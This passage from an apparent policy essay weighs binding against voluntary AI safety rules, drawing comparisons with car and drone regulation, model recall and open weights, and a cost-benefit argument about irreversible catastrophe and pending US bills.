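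The small number of companies helps because a regulator can easily notice who fails to report. But only five of the nine developers in the July index signed the September accord. The other four, Mistral and three Chinese companies, compete with the signatories for many of the same customers. The braking pledge, in contrast, covered almost the whole US market, so a company that kept its word lost few sales to outsiders. Anthropic's complaint about rivals blazing ahead is therefore stronger than the same complaint would have been from a carmaker in 2016.

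Whether a company can recall a model depends on how it distributes it. If customers reach the model through the company's own computers, the company can withdraw or alter it for everyone at once, as Anthropic had to do in June. This is easier than recalling a car, though it doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can retrieve the copies. Mistral, which publishes its weights, told Axios that this lets customers add the controls they need and lets outsiders examine the models. Both are real benefits, but neither helps if someone finds a serious danger after release. Stolen weights can't be retrieved either, so the ability to recall a model also depends on the security of its weights, the weakest item in Wang and colleagues' study.

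### Fast change and irreversible harm

AI changes faster than committees have revised safety standards for machines. The robot standard ISO 10218 took nearly eight years to update, whereas Anthropic issued four versions of its scaling policy between February and May 2026. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly by technological progress. A law requiring the tests used in 2023 would probably now direct attention to the wrong dangers.

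That is a good argument for keeping technical tests in documents that experts can revise quickly, but a weaker one for keeping the duty itself voluntary. The EU code, like Remote ID, leaves the method flexible under a binding duty. Without a binding duty, a company can weaken its safeguards as quickly as it can strengthen them. DJI weakened its flight blocks, and four leading AI developers weakened their promises to pause.

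The main argument for early rules is that some harm could be severe and irreversible. Car and robot safety improved partly because engineers and regulators could study accidents and correct their causes. As Stelling and colleagues observe, harm that is global or permanent removes that opportunity. Suppose an early rule costs $10 billion a year in delayed or abandoned products, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. No incident record could show so small a change, so waiting for the kind of evidence that exists for robotaxis means, in practice, deciding against the rule.

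The same calculation gives supporters of early rules a reason for caution. A rule that held back careful developers but not careless ones could just as easily raise the risk by 0.1 points, and nobody could measure that either. This is Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally, and much of Stratfor's argument against the June restrictions, where the concern is China. The argument is strongest against rules that bind only some of the leading companies. It is much weaker against duties to report incidents, give independent testers access and protect model weights, because these need not slow a careful company much and don't depend on knowing in advance which danger will matter.

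In early December 2026, members of Congress proposed or revised three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judges the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Unlike the draft SELF DRIVE Act, none of the three bills would displace stricter state laws. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the past 18 months, Anthropic alone has replaced its safety policy four times.
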